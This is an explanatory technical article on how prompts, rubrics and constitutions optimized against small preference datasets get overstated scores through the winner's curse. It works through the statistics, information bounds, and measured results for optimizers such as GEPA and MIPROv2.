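# Overfitting of Optimized Prompts and Specifications to Small Preference Datasets

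## What does it mean to optimize a prompt or specification on preference data?

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for wording that makes a language model perform a task better. A language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Developers steer it largely through the text they give it, such as a system prompt on how to treat customers, a rubric for grading essays, or a list of principles for choosing between two answers. Each of these is a *specification*, which is any natural-language text that describes how a model should behave or judge.

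Developers used to write specifications by hand and adjust them by trial and error. Since about 2022, researchers have built programs called optimizers that automate this, usually with a language model writing the candidate texts. An optimizer needs a numerical score to compare candidates. For arithmetic, the score can come from marking answers right or wrong. Tone, helpfulness and tact have no answer key, so optimizers usually rely on records of what people preferred.

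### Preference pairs and judge models

Preference data usually consists of preference pairs. Each pair has one request, two responses, and a label for the response that a person preferred. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. One response gives four steps. The other gives the same four steps after a paragraph on the chemistry of tannins. A reader picks the first. The label records that choice but not the reason, which may have been brevity, layout or a dislike of chemistry.

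A *judge model* is a language model that receives the specification, the request and both responses, and uses the specification to choose between the responses. The specification's *agreement* is the share of preference pairs on which the judge model chooses the response the person preferred. Random guessing gives 50%.

Agreement depends on both the specification and the judge model that applies it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when two principles conflict or none fits. They applied the same principles in two ways, first by giving a judge model the whole list, then by counting one vote per principle. The two methods chose the same response on only 73% of the test pairs. A figure such as "65% agreement" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model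 judged the responses and how it applied the principles.

### The propose-score-keep loop

A team might start with 100 labelled pairs and a one-line specification, "Choose the more helpful response." The judge model applies it to all 100 pairs and agrees with the human labels on 61. The optimizer then prompts a language model with a few of the 39 misses to write a better specification. The new version adds a sentence about preferring answers that get to the steps quickly, and it scores 64, so it replaces the original. The next rewrite scores 62 and is discarded. After thirty rounds, the best version scores 70, and the team reports an improvement of nine points.

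The 100 pairs in this story are the *selection set*, the labelled examples the optimizer uses to decide which candidate to keep. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find the same keep-if-better step in prompt optimizers, in agents that revise their own tools and in systems that search for better computer programs. In their experiments, the proposing model reads the current instruction, a description of the task and four failures, then writes four rewrites. The basic rule, which they call greedy, adopts the best of the four if it gets even one more match on the selection set than the current instruction.

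*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, which has a model guess instructions from examples and returns the one that scores highest. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) introduced ProTeGi, which adds written criticism of the current prompt. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which shows the model its earlier prompts with their scores.

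### How GEPA and MIPROv2 choose a winner

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposing model much more information than a score. The optimizer splits its labelled examples into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it runs an existing candidate on a few examples from the feedback set, then gives a language model the candidate's text, the task model's written reasoning, the scores, and any written comments on what went wrong. The language model considers which part of the text led to the failures and rewrites it. With preference pairs, the comments could include any reasons annotators gave for their choices. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using human explanations of this kind.

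The rewrite first has to beat its parent on the same handful of examples. If it does, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to a pool. To decide which candidate in the pool to rewrite next, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score on each example in the selection set. It discards any candidate that another one dominates, then draws at random from the rest, with odds proportional to the number of examples on which each one leads. A candidate with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it succeeds on some examples where the others fail. When optimization ends, however, GEPA returns only the candidate with the highest overall score on the selection set, according to *GEPA in depth* from DSPy, a software library that includes both GEPA and MIPROv2 and calls the selection set the validation set.

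Optimization can produce long texts. For one step of a question-answering system, Agrawal and colleagues started with a single line asking for a search query. GEPA returned a page of instructions with headings, a strategy, and a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This query looks very much like a leftover from one training question. It may illustrate a rule that helps with all questions, or it may help only with questions like that one, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

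MIPROv2, by contrast, writes all its candidate instructions before it starts searching for the best one. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced its predecessor, MIPRO. According to DSPy's documentation, MIPROv2 first runs the task on training examples and saves successful runs as possible demonstrations. A language model then drafts a batch of instructions from a summary of the data, a summary of the program, the saved demonstrations and a random tip such as "be creative". Next, MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model predicts from the scores so far which combinations of instruction and demonstrations to try next. Each trial uses a random batch of examples, 35 by default. At regular intervals, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average score and evaluates it on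 the full selection set. It returns the combination that scores highest on the full set.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge that with a fixed pool, results from the search can't be used to improve the instructions themselves. But a fixed pool makes the final score easier to interpret, because the selection set in MIPROv2 only chooses among instructions that already exist. In GEPA, the selection set also determines which candidates get rewritten, so it influences which texts are created.

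Both optimizers first proved themselves on tasks with checkable answers, but they need only a metric, and human judgments can supply one. In *SPLICE* (2026), an optimizer rewrote a judge model's rubric so that its scores would rank responses as human raters had ranked them in a dataset named HelpSteer2. The winning rubric contained explicit "default high" wording that the original lacked, presumably because it suited the habits of those raters. The datasets can be very small. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts rate 30 answers from an AstraZeneca research assistant, used answers with human ratings to optimize a judge model, and reported that its alignment with the experts' majority vote rose from 0.80 to 0.86. (They optimized the worked examples in the prompt and left its wording alone.)

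### Inverse Constitutional AI

The idea of searching for a specification that explains preference pairs goes back to *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, the constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead starts from a set of preference pairs and uses a five-step algorithm to look for the constitution, of at most n principles, that lets a judge model best reproduce the original labels.

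1. **Generate.** A language model looks at one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, for example "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** Many proposals nearly coincide, so the algorithm converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups those that lie close together.
3. **Subsample.** It keeps one principle at random from each group.
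4. **Test.** A language model applies every surviving principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, for the second, or for "not relevant". The algorithm compares the votes with the labels.
5. **Filter.** It throws out principles that do not help, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs (the default). It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and returns the top n.

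This method runs once instead of looping, but it has the same structure. The first three steps propose candidates, and the last two score them and decide which to keep. When Findeis and colleagues removed the two scoring steps (4 and 5), performance fell on every dataset they tried, and by more than when they removed anything else.

The 10% rule in the last step is there because a principle that a model derives from one pair may fit only that pair. Clifford and colleagues generated principles in the same way from PRISM, a collection of conversations with ratings from a diverse group of people, but selected them by a different method without such a rule. One of the selected principles was to prefer the response that "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures", which probably applies to few other conversations. They also found that two language models produced very different constitutions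 from the same PRISM data. One emphasized empathy and relationships, and the other emphasized practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The two scored 65.7% and 66.0% on held-out pairs, so very different constitutions can agree with preferences about equally well.

Findeis and colleagues tested their constitutions on new pairs. From AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons each judged by four annotators, they drew 65 pairs to build a constitution and another 65 to test it. With the original labels, the constitution made almost no difference because the choices of the judge model, GPT-4o, were already similar to the annotators'. They therefore reversed every label. GPT-4o's choices then matched about 27% of the unseen labels without a constitution and about 66% with one built from 65 reversed pairs. A short list of principles drawn from a small sample can evidently carry information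 to new cases.

In other runs they had no test pairs. They wrote personal constitutions for two users of the Chatbot Arena website from 9 and 12 recorded preferences, and constitutions for two demographic groups from 30 and 80 pairs, then measured each constitution's agreement with the same pairs used to write it. They consider this acceptable for explaining existing data, which seems right, but it would not support a claim about what those users will prefer in the future.

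### Three jobs for labelled data

An optimization run can use labelled examples in three ways, and it matters whether the same examples are used in more than one. The language model reads some examples, or descriptions of the failures on them, before it proposes candidates. The selection set is used to rank those candidates. The *held-out set* consists of labelled examples that influenced no choice made during the search, and it is used only to measure how good the final specification is. A pair is no longer held out once somebody uses its score to choose between versions.

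A user can easily, by accident, use the same examples to guide the proposer and to choose the winning candidate. This happens in DSPy's version of GEPA when the user supplies no separate validation set, because the training set is used in its place. Hu and Tang had a milder form of the problem in their exploratory runs, where they showed the proposer failures from the selection set. Enlarging that set therefore changed both the precision of the scores and the information available to the proposer. For their main study, they took the failures from a separate pool of 256 items and kept another 600 items for held-out scoring.

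DSPy's general advice is that 30 examples often bring substantial value but that developers should aim for at least 300, with 20% for training and 80% for validation. This split reverses the usual practice with neural networks, probably because a language model can write a sensible rule after reading a few examples, but it takes many to tell which of two decent rules is better. The optimizer uses both sets, so the validation score does not measure performance on fresh data. Developers need a separate held-out set for that.

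### The standard error of an agreement rate

Even a specification that nobody optimized will score somewhat differently on each new sample of pairs. Take a fixed specification whose true agreement, over all the pairs it might ever meet, is p. On any one pair drawn at random the judge model matches the person with probability p, like a weighted coin. The variance of one such toss is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average over n independent pairs is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root:

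standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a true agreement of 65% and 100 pairs, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/100), or about 4.8 percentage points. An agreement of 65% is realistic, since constitutions from the original algorithm averaged 64.5% on held-out pairs in Clifford and colleagues' tests. About two samples in three would give a measured rate between 60% and 70%, and nineteen in twenty between roughly 56% and 74%. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, halving it takes four times as many pairs.

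The formula assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the judgments one cares about. Preference labels don't fit that assumption well, if only because another person might have labelled some of the same pairs differently. The formula also assumes that someone fixed the specification before looking at the pairs. This is false by design on a selection set, because the optimizer chose the winning specification for its score on those pairs, and part of a winning score is usually luck. The team with the tablecloth question saw agreement rise from 61 to 70 on the 100 pairs that guided its search, but some of that improvement may not carry over to judgments people have yet to make.

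## Why does the score used to choose a specification overstate its quality?

If a specification is fixed in advance, its score may be too high or too low by chance, but these errors average out over many samples of preference pairs. An optimizer picks the candidate with the highest score, which favors candidates whose scores are too high by chance on the sample it used. The winning score is therefore too high on average, even if every candidate's score was an unbiased estimate before the choice.

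Economists call this the *winner's curse*. A reader's comment on the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) gives an example from contract bidding. If contractors estimate the cost of a job with random errors, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated it and will probably lose money. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people pick the option with the highest estimated value and then find that it falls short of the estimate.

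### The best of 64 equal specifications

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. Suppose an optimizer has 64 specifications, each of which matches human preferences on exactly 65% of all the pairs it could be tested on. The optimizer scores them on the same 100 pairs and returns the one with the highest score. As calculated earlier, each score has a standard error of about 4.8 points.

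To find how far above 65 the highest score will be, treat each score as 65 plus 4.8 times a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). We then need the average size of the largest of n such draws, which is usually written κ. For a particular draw to be the largest and to equal x, it has to land at x while the other n − 1 draws all land below x. Any of the n draws could be the largest, so

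κ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this integral in a more general form that also covers the second largest draw, the third largest and so on. A computer can evaluate it numerically, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, found a shortcut that works for anything from 2 to 100 million draws: κ ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For 64 draws it gives 2.34.

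Multiplying 2.34 by 4.8 gives about 11 points. The winner will appear to agree with people on about 76% of pairs, but it will agree on only 65% of new pairs. The difference between a specification's score on the selection set and its score on held-out pairs is its *inflation*, which accounts for the winner's whole lead in this example.

The calculation assumed that the 64 errors were independent, which is unlikely for specifications. If two specifications each had 65% agreement and independent errors, the judge model's choices under them would differ on 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 46%, of the pairs. Rewrites of one text usually produce fewer differences than that. If a pair has an odd label, the judge will choose wrongly under nearly all of the rewrites.

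Suppose instead that the errors have a correlation of one half, which corresponds to two specifications making different choices on about 23% of the pairs. Half the variance of each error is then common to all 64 specifications. This common part shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which specification wins, and it averages zero. Only the part specific to each specification inflates the winning score on average. That part has a standard error of 4.8 × √½, or 3.4 points, so the expected overstatement is 2.34 × 3.4, or about 8 points.

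The same arithmetic for other numbers of candidates, still with 65% true agreement and 100 pairs, gives:

| Candidates | Average largest draw (κ) | Inflation if errors are independent | Inflation if errors correlate at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 64 | 2.34 | 11.2 points | 7.9 points |
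| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.5 points | 10.9 points |

Inflation grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. A team that tries four wordings by hand and keeps the best already gets a noticeably inflated score, while going from 64 candidates to 1,000 adds only three or four points. Using four times as many preference pairs halves the inflation.

Overfitting can happen without training a model. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) warn social scientists that they can overfit just by refining a prompt against a validation set, and advise them to decide in advance what level of agreement is good enough, partly so that they know when to stop refining.

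### When some candidates really are better

The optimizer's curse is weaker when candidates differ in quality, as real ones do, because a specification that is far better than its rivals doesn't need luck to win. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options. When the options were equally good, the winner's estimated value exceeded its true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. When their true values were one standard error apart, the best option won 73% of the time and the average excess was 0.54 standard errors. At three standard errors apart, the excess was only 0.07. (These figures come from their 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of a simulation error.) With 100 pairs, three specifications with true agreement of 60%, 65% and 70% would still produce a winner whose score overstates its true agreement by two to three percentage points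 on average.

Hu and Tang model this for one round of a propose-score-keep loop. The optimizer has a current specification, the incumbent, and K rewrites of it. It scores them all on the same n examples and looks at each rewrite's gain over the incumbent. The model splits that gain into three terms:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + individual error

A rewrite's true gain is how much better it would do than the incumbent over all possible examples. This gain varies across rewrites, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and μ is negative if the average rewrite is worse than the incumbent.

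The shared error arises because the optimizer compares all K rewrites with the same incumbent on the same examples. If the incumbent scored too low on those examples by chance, every rewrite's gain looks too large by the same amount. The individual error is the chance error in each rewrite's own score, with standard deviation e.

The *overstatement* is the measured gain minus the true gain. For the rewrite with the best measured gain, Hu and Tang prove that its average is

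overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ + average shared error

where σ = √(s² + e²), h = s²/(s² + e²), and κ is the average largest of K normal draws, as before. The product σκ is how far the best-looking rewrite stands above the average rewrite in its round. The fraction h of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. Animal breeders use the same equation. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the next generation inherits only part of their extra weight, because some of it came from good feeding. On fresh examples, the average shared error is zero.

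Suppose an optimizer produces four rewrites whose true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, with individual errors of 3 points. Then σ is 5, h is 16/25 or 0.64, and κ is 1.03. The highest score is about 5.2 points above the average of the four, of which about 3.3 points are real and 1.9 are luck. With four times as many examples, the individual error falls to 1.5 points and the overstatement to about 0.5. The overstatement falls by more than half because more accurate scores also make a good rewrite more likely to win. If the rewrites don't differ in quality, s and h are both zero, and the formula reduces to e × κ, which gives the 8 points calculated above for 64 specifications with correlated errors.

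e can be estimated from an optimizer's logs. Examples on which two rewrites get the same result add nothing to the difference between their scores, so e² is the variance of the per-example difference between two rewrites, divided by 2n. In Hu and Tang's runs on classification and arithmetic, the individual part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in a measured gain. A share near half is expected because a gain is the difference between two scores, one of which is the incumbent's. Their figures imply an individual error of roughly 1 to 3.5 points on 100 examples.

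### Why acceptance makes the bias worse

The formula describes the highest-scoring rewrite in every round, including rounds in which the optimizer keeps the incumbent. The greedy rule adopts a rewrite only if its measured gain is positive. This condition hardly changes the bias when most rewrites are improvements, because it rules out few of them. But if most rewrites are harmful, one usually needs favorable measurement error to pass, so the bias is larger among the rewrites that are adopted.

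Hu and Tang consider a single rewrite that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard error. Its measured gain is correct on average across all measurements, but the optimizer adopts it only when the error in its favour exceeds one standard error. This happens about 16% of the time, and the average error in those cases is 1.53 standard errors. If the standard error is 4 points, the optimizer records an average gain of about 2 points when it adopts a rewrite that is actually 4 points worse. The average error for an adopted rewrite is 0.80 standard errors if the rewrite makes no difference, and 0.29 if it is truly better by one standard error.

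Harmful rewrites are common. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace. Later rewrites lowered performance by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. For rewrites adopted in the first round with 16 examples, accounting for the acceptance step raised the predicted overstatement from 6.0 to 9.0 points, close to the observed average of 9.1.

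### A limit based on information

Hu and Tang's model requires bell-shaped errors and a rough estimate of how much the candidates differ. In *The Price of Choosing Examples*, Li and Long (2026) prove a limit on the overstatement that requires neither. It uses the mutual information between the data and the final prompt, including the record of how somebody chose it. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero if a team picks its specification without looking at the labels, and very large if the specification quotes all the labelled pairs.

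Write I for the mutual information and k for the number of examples behind the reported score. If each example counts between 0 and 1, as a match or a miss does, then

average gap between score and truth ≤ √(I / 2k)

The proof starts with an imaginary case in which a new set of k examples replaces the old one after the search has finished. The specification cannot have benefited from luck on the new examples, so the gap averages zero, and large gaps are no likelier than under a bell curve with variance 1/(4k). In the real case, the specification depends on the examples. A standard inequality limits how far that dependence can move the average. For any positive number λ,

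average gap ≤ I/λ + λ/(8k)

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8kI), where it equals √(I/2k). Li and Long credit the underlying theorem to Xu and Raginsky, and their own contribution was to apply it to only the k examples that produce the score, which may be a small part of a larger collection.

If the search must choose one of M specifications written beforehand, I, the information its result carries about the data, doesn't need to be measured because it is at most log M, the natural logarithm of M. The average gap is then at most √(log M / (2k)). With 64 candidates and 64 examples, this bound is √(4.16/128) ≈ 0.18, or 18 points.

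The best-of-M calculation provides a check on the limit of 18 points. Suppose all 64 candidates have independent errors and 50% true agreement, the rate at which scores vary most by chance. The standard error on 64 pairs is then 6.25 points. Multiplying it by κ, which is 2.34 for 64 candidates, gives about 15 points, a little under the limit. The limit uses the same formula with √(2 log M), here 2.88, in place of κ. The two multipliers converge slowly as M grows. For four candidates, κ is 1.03 and √(2 log M) is 1.67.

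No proof can improve the √(I/k) rate in general. Li and Long construct a case with about e^I candidates, each with an independent 50% chance of being right on each example, and a search that keeps the candidate with the highest score. The average gap is then at least a constant times √(I/k) when I is between 1 and k/16. When I is much larger than log k but much smaller than k, even the constant in the upper limit is exact. This worst case is the earlier example of equally good specifications with independent errors.

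Real gaps can be much smaller than the 18-point limit because ordinary candidates are more alike than in the worst case and also differ in quality. Li and Long had two language models sort bank customers' messages by topic, using 64 prompt recipes fixed in advance. With 64 examples, the best-scoring recipe's average gap was 2.3 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. The limit is therefore a poor estimate of a typical gap, but it can support guarantees for searches whose candidates nobody has studied.

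### Fixed menus and adaptive reuse

Most optimizers don't stop after one choice. They use the scores from one round to decide what to write next and then score the new candidates on the same examples, which statisticians call *adaptive reuse*. Li and Long show that the information adds up over the rounds:

total I = I from round 1 + new I from round 2 + new I from round 3 + ...

Each term counts only what a round reveals beyond the earlier ones. If every round offers M options, R rounds can reveal at most R × log M. Three rounds with four options each give 3 × log 4, or log 64, so the limit with 64 examples is again 18 points. The optimizer in this example writes only 12 texts, but the limit depends on how many different texts it could have ended with. That number is 64, because the options in each round depend on the earlier choices.

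The limit quickly becomes very loose as searches get longer. The team with the tablecloth question ran thirty rounds on 100 pairs, and each round ended in a decision to keep or discard one rewrite. Thirty such decisions can carry up to 30 × ln 2, or 20.8, nats of information about the pairs, which allows an average gap of 32 points. The team reported a gain of nine points, which is small enough that the theorem can't rule out luck, though it doesn't imply that the gain was luck.

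Even 32 points is too low a limit for that team, because it counts only the keep-or-discard decisions. The proposing model also read some of the misses and could copy details from them into the next specification. An optimizer such as OPRO shows the proposing model earlier prompts with their scores, which also carry information about the pairs. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log 101, or 4.6 nats, compared with 0.7 for a keep-or-discard decision.

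These extra routes don't matter for MIPROv2 because its pool of instructions is fixed. It must return one of a fixed number of combinations, and the logarithm of that number limits how much information the result can carry about the selection set, however it searches. The count must include every combination it could have returned, even those it never tried. GEPA has no fixed pool. One can still add up the information from each of its rounds, but the total must include everything the proposing model received from the selection set.

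Adaptive reuse also changes the shared error in Hu and Tang's model. After the first adoption, the incumbent has itself been chosen for its high score on the reused examples, and part of that score is luck. Unless a new rewrite inherits the same luck, its measured gain over the incumbent will be too low, and the optimizer may reject a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. It is consistent with their finding that later adoptions overstated their gains by less than the fresh-example model predicts. The final specification's score can still become more inflated, because each adoption's overstatement adds to the inflation already there.

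### An inflated score does not mean a worse specification

Gelman points out that the curse affects the estimate, and that the decision may still be perfectly good. When 64 specifications are equally good, choosing the one with the luckiest score does no harm. When they differ, the highest scorer is still a sensible choice, as in the example where the highest-scoring of four rewrites was truly 3.3 points better than their average. Li and Long similarly argue that a method may find excellent examples for a prompt even if the score used to choose them may be poor evidence of how well the prompt will do.

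The best of several rewrites can still be worse than the text it replaces. If the average rewrite loses 10 points, one that is 3.3 points better than average still loses almost 7. Hu and Tang describe a case in which this happens repeatedly. Suppose that every rewrite is exactly 2 points worse than the incumbent, that individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the optimizer draws new examples for each round. Leaving the shared error aside, a single rewrite would look like an improvement about 25% of the time, and at least one of four would about 69% of the time. Each adoption would lower true agreement by 2 points while the optimizer recorded a gain. Writing more candidates per round would speed up the decline, while using four times as many examples would cut the 69% to about 32%. This case is extreme, since real rewrites vary in quality. Hu and Tang's pre-registered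 runs also did not confirm a decline that had appeared in their exploratory runs.

The selection-set score rises whether or not the search finds a better specification, so a team needs held-out pairs to check whether it did. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains that scoring the winner on separate data removes the winner's curse, the overstatement caused by picking the highest-scoring option, if the estimate for each option is unbiased. Agreement with human labels meets this condition because the judge model can apply any specification to any labelled pair, and the share of matches on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of agreement in the population it came from.

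The refugee-assignment policies that Bastani and colleagues study are harder to check because nobody observes whether a person sent to one city would have found work in another. Analysts often fill in these missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Bastani and colleagues simulated a world in which no policy could beat random assignment, and the standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data doesn't reliably prevent this, because the models can have systematic errors that the search exploits. A team could run into the same problem if it used a model's guesses instead of human preferences to both choose and check a specification.

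## How large is the overstatement in measured optimization runs?

The overstatement depends partly on how much an optimizer's candidates really differ. Nobody knows that difference in advance, so researchers measure the overstatement directly by running an optimizer and then scoring its starting and final texts on a large held-out set. The OPRO paper gave an early hint of the problem in 2023, reporting that the optimizer's prompts often scored higher on the training questions used to rank them than on test questions. Hu and Tang have since measured the effect in much more detail.

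### A pre-registered study with 16, 64 and 256 examples

All three tasks have right answers. In TREC, a model sorts questions by which of 50 kinds of answer they require, such as a date or a person. In Banking77, it sorts customers' messages to an online bank into 77 categories. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. The main study used small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and each model rewrote its own instructions.

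Every run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." The loop then ran for 20 rounds under the greedy rule, using one fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 examples. Hu and Tang scored the results on 600 held-out examples, so the difference between two instructions has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

They had already done exploratory runs, with three repetitions of each configuration. Before starting the main study, they wrote down five hypotheses and how they would test them, a practice known as pre-registration. It guards against a winner's curse in the research itself, where someone tries several analyses and publishes the one that looks best. The main study had 336 runs, new held-out examples and eight repetitions of each main configuration. (They finished the analysis script about ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 were complete, and they disclose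 this.)

The table gives the final instruction's average inflation under the greedy rule and its average held-out gain over the starting sentence, both in percentage points.

| Model and task | Inflation with 16 examples | with 64 | with 256 | Held-out gain with 16 examples | with 64 | with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
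| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was the study's clearest result, although on Banking77 it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). If all rewrites were equally good, 16 times as many examples would cut the inflation to a quarter, as happened on GSM8K. On TREC, the inflation fell to less than a tenth. The selection model predicts this steeper fall when some rewrites are better than others, as was evidently the case on TREC.

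Much of the inflation appeared in the first few rounds. With 16 examples, the inflation averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten, after subtracting the starting sentence's chance error on those examples. With 256 examples, it averaged only 1.7 points in the last ten rounds.

The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. This happened on TREC, where the 1.5B model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but not on GSM8K. They also expected the loop to reduce performance on Banking77, because the exploratory runs with 16 examples had lost 5.4 points there. The new runs lost 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The selection-set score rose by 12.5 points in those runs, so anyone reading the logs would have seen steady progress, even though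 the resulting instruction was no better than "Classify the customer message." The last two hypotheses were that two stricter acceptance rules would each beat the greedy rule over whole runs, but neither did.

Real progress is hard partly because so few rewrites help after the first round. Even when a stronger 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rewrites for the 1.5B model, only 9% to 20% of the later ones helped.

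### Starting from a competent instruction

Starting from a bare sentence leaves a lot of room for improvement. When Hu and Tang switched to a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. A figure above 100% means that later rounds lost some of that gain. Most teams that optimize a specification already have a decent one, so a more realistic test starts with a decent specification.

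Hu and Tang restarted the loop from an instruction that one of their earlier runs had produced. With 16 selection examples, the selection-set score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by only −1.5 and +0.2 points, so on average there was no real improvement. With 256 examples, the selection-set score rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. These figures are averages over eight repetitions. Hu and Tang added the last four after seeing the results of the first four, which makes the exact figures less trustworthy than the pre-registered ones, but the pattern was similar in both sets of four.

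### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested the two optimizers described earlier. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks, and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the candidate instructions. The table shows average gains over the starting program across five runs, both on the validation set used for selection and on held-out examples.

| Optimizer and task | Validation gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Validation gain, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
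|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation examples, GEPA's measured gain on TREC was twice the real gain, and nearly all of its measured gain on Banking77 was due to chance. These figures matter to someone who runs GEPA and takes its validation score as the result. They don't cast doubt on the gains in GEPA's own paper, which come from separate test sets.

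The larger validation set removed most of GEPA's overstatement but did not improve the programs it returned. Hu and Tang stopped the comparison at 1,000 evaluations, where one evaluation means running one candidate on one example. Scoring one candidate on all 256 validation examples uses about a quarter of that budget, and GEPA had found only three candidates by the time the budget ran out. With 16 validation examples, it had completed about ten times as many rounds of reflection. The larger set therefore let GEPA choose more reliably among candidates but left it far fewer to choose from.

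The held-out scores fit this explanation. On TREC with 16 examples, the best candidate that Hu and Tang checked was on average 4.9 points better than the one GEPA returned. With 256 examples the difference was 0.2 points. (Some of the 4.9 points must be luck too, since they come from picking the best of about a dozen held-out scores.)

A longer search gave similar results. After 2,250 evaluations, GEPA's pool held 91 programs with 16 validation examples and 9 with 256, yet the held-out gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. Most of the possible gain probably came from replacing the bare sentence with any sensible instruction, which GEPA did with either set. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best earlier program, its score on 16 validation examples still rose by 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

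MIPROv2 is a cleaner test of selection because it chooses from a fixed pool of instructions. Hu and Tang gave it almost exactly the same 16 proposed instructions with both validation sets, and 24 trials each time, so the larger set mainly improved the choice among them. The larger set required 16 times as many evaluations and raised the held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points. A set of 16 examples often can't separate the candidates. In three of the ten runs with 16 examples, six to nine instructions tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 returned the starting instruction because it came first.

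The selection model predicted the size of these effects only roughly. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. An underestimate makes sense, because GEPA also uses its validation scores to guide its rewriting.

### Measurements with other models and optimizers

Overstatement also occurs with larger models. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to rewrite the two system prompts of a research agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Its reward, from 0 to 1, depends largely on language models' judgments of whether the answer is correct and the sources support the claims. Three runs with 24 validation questions raised the validation reward by 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147. On 500 questions about other topics, the gains were 0.079, 0.130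 and 0.112. These gains were substantial, but the average validation gain was about twice as large.

In the run with the 0.202 gain, nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the overstatement came from choosing among candidates with a small sample and a noisy judge. The memorized answers do not seem to explain it, because the validation questions covered different topics, and even on the training questions the prompt gained only 0.090, about as much as on new topics.

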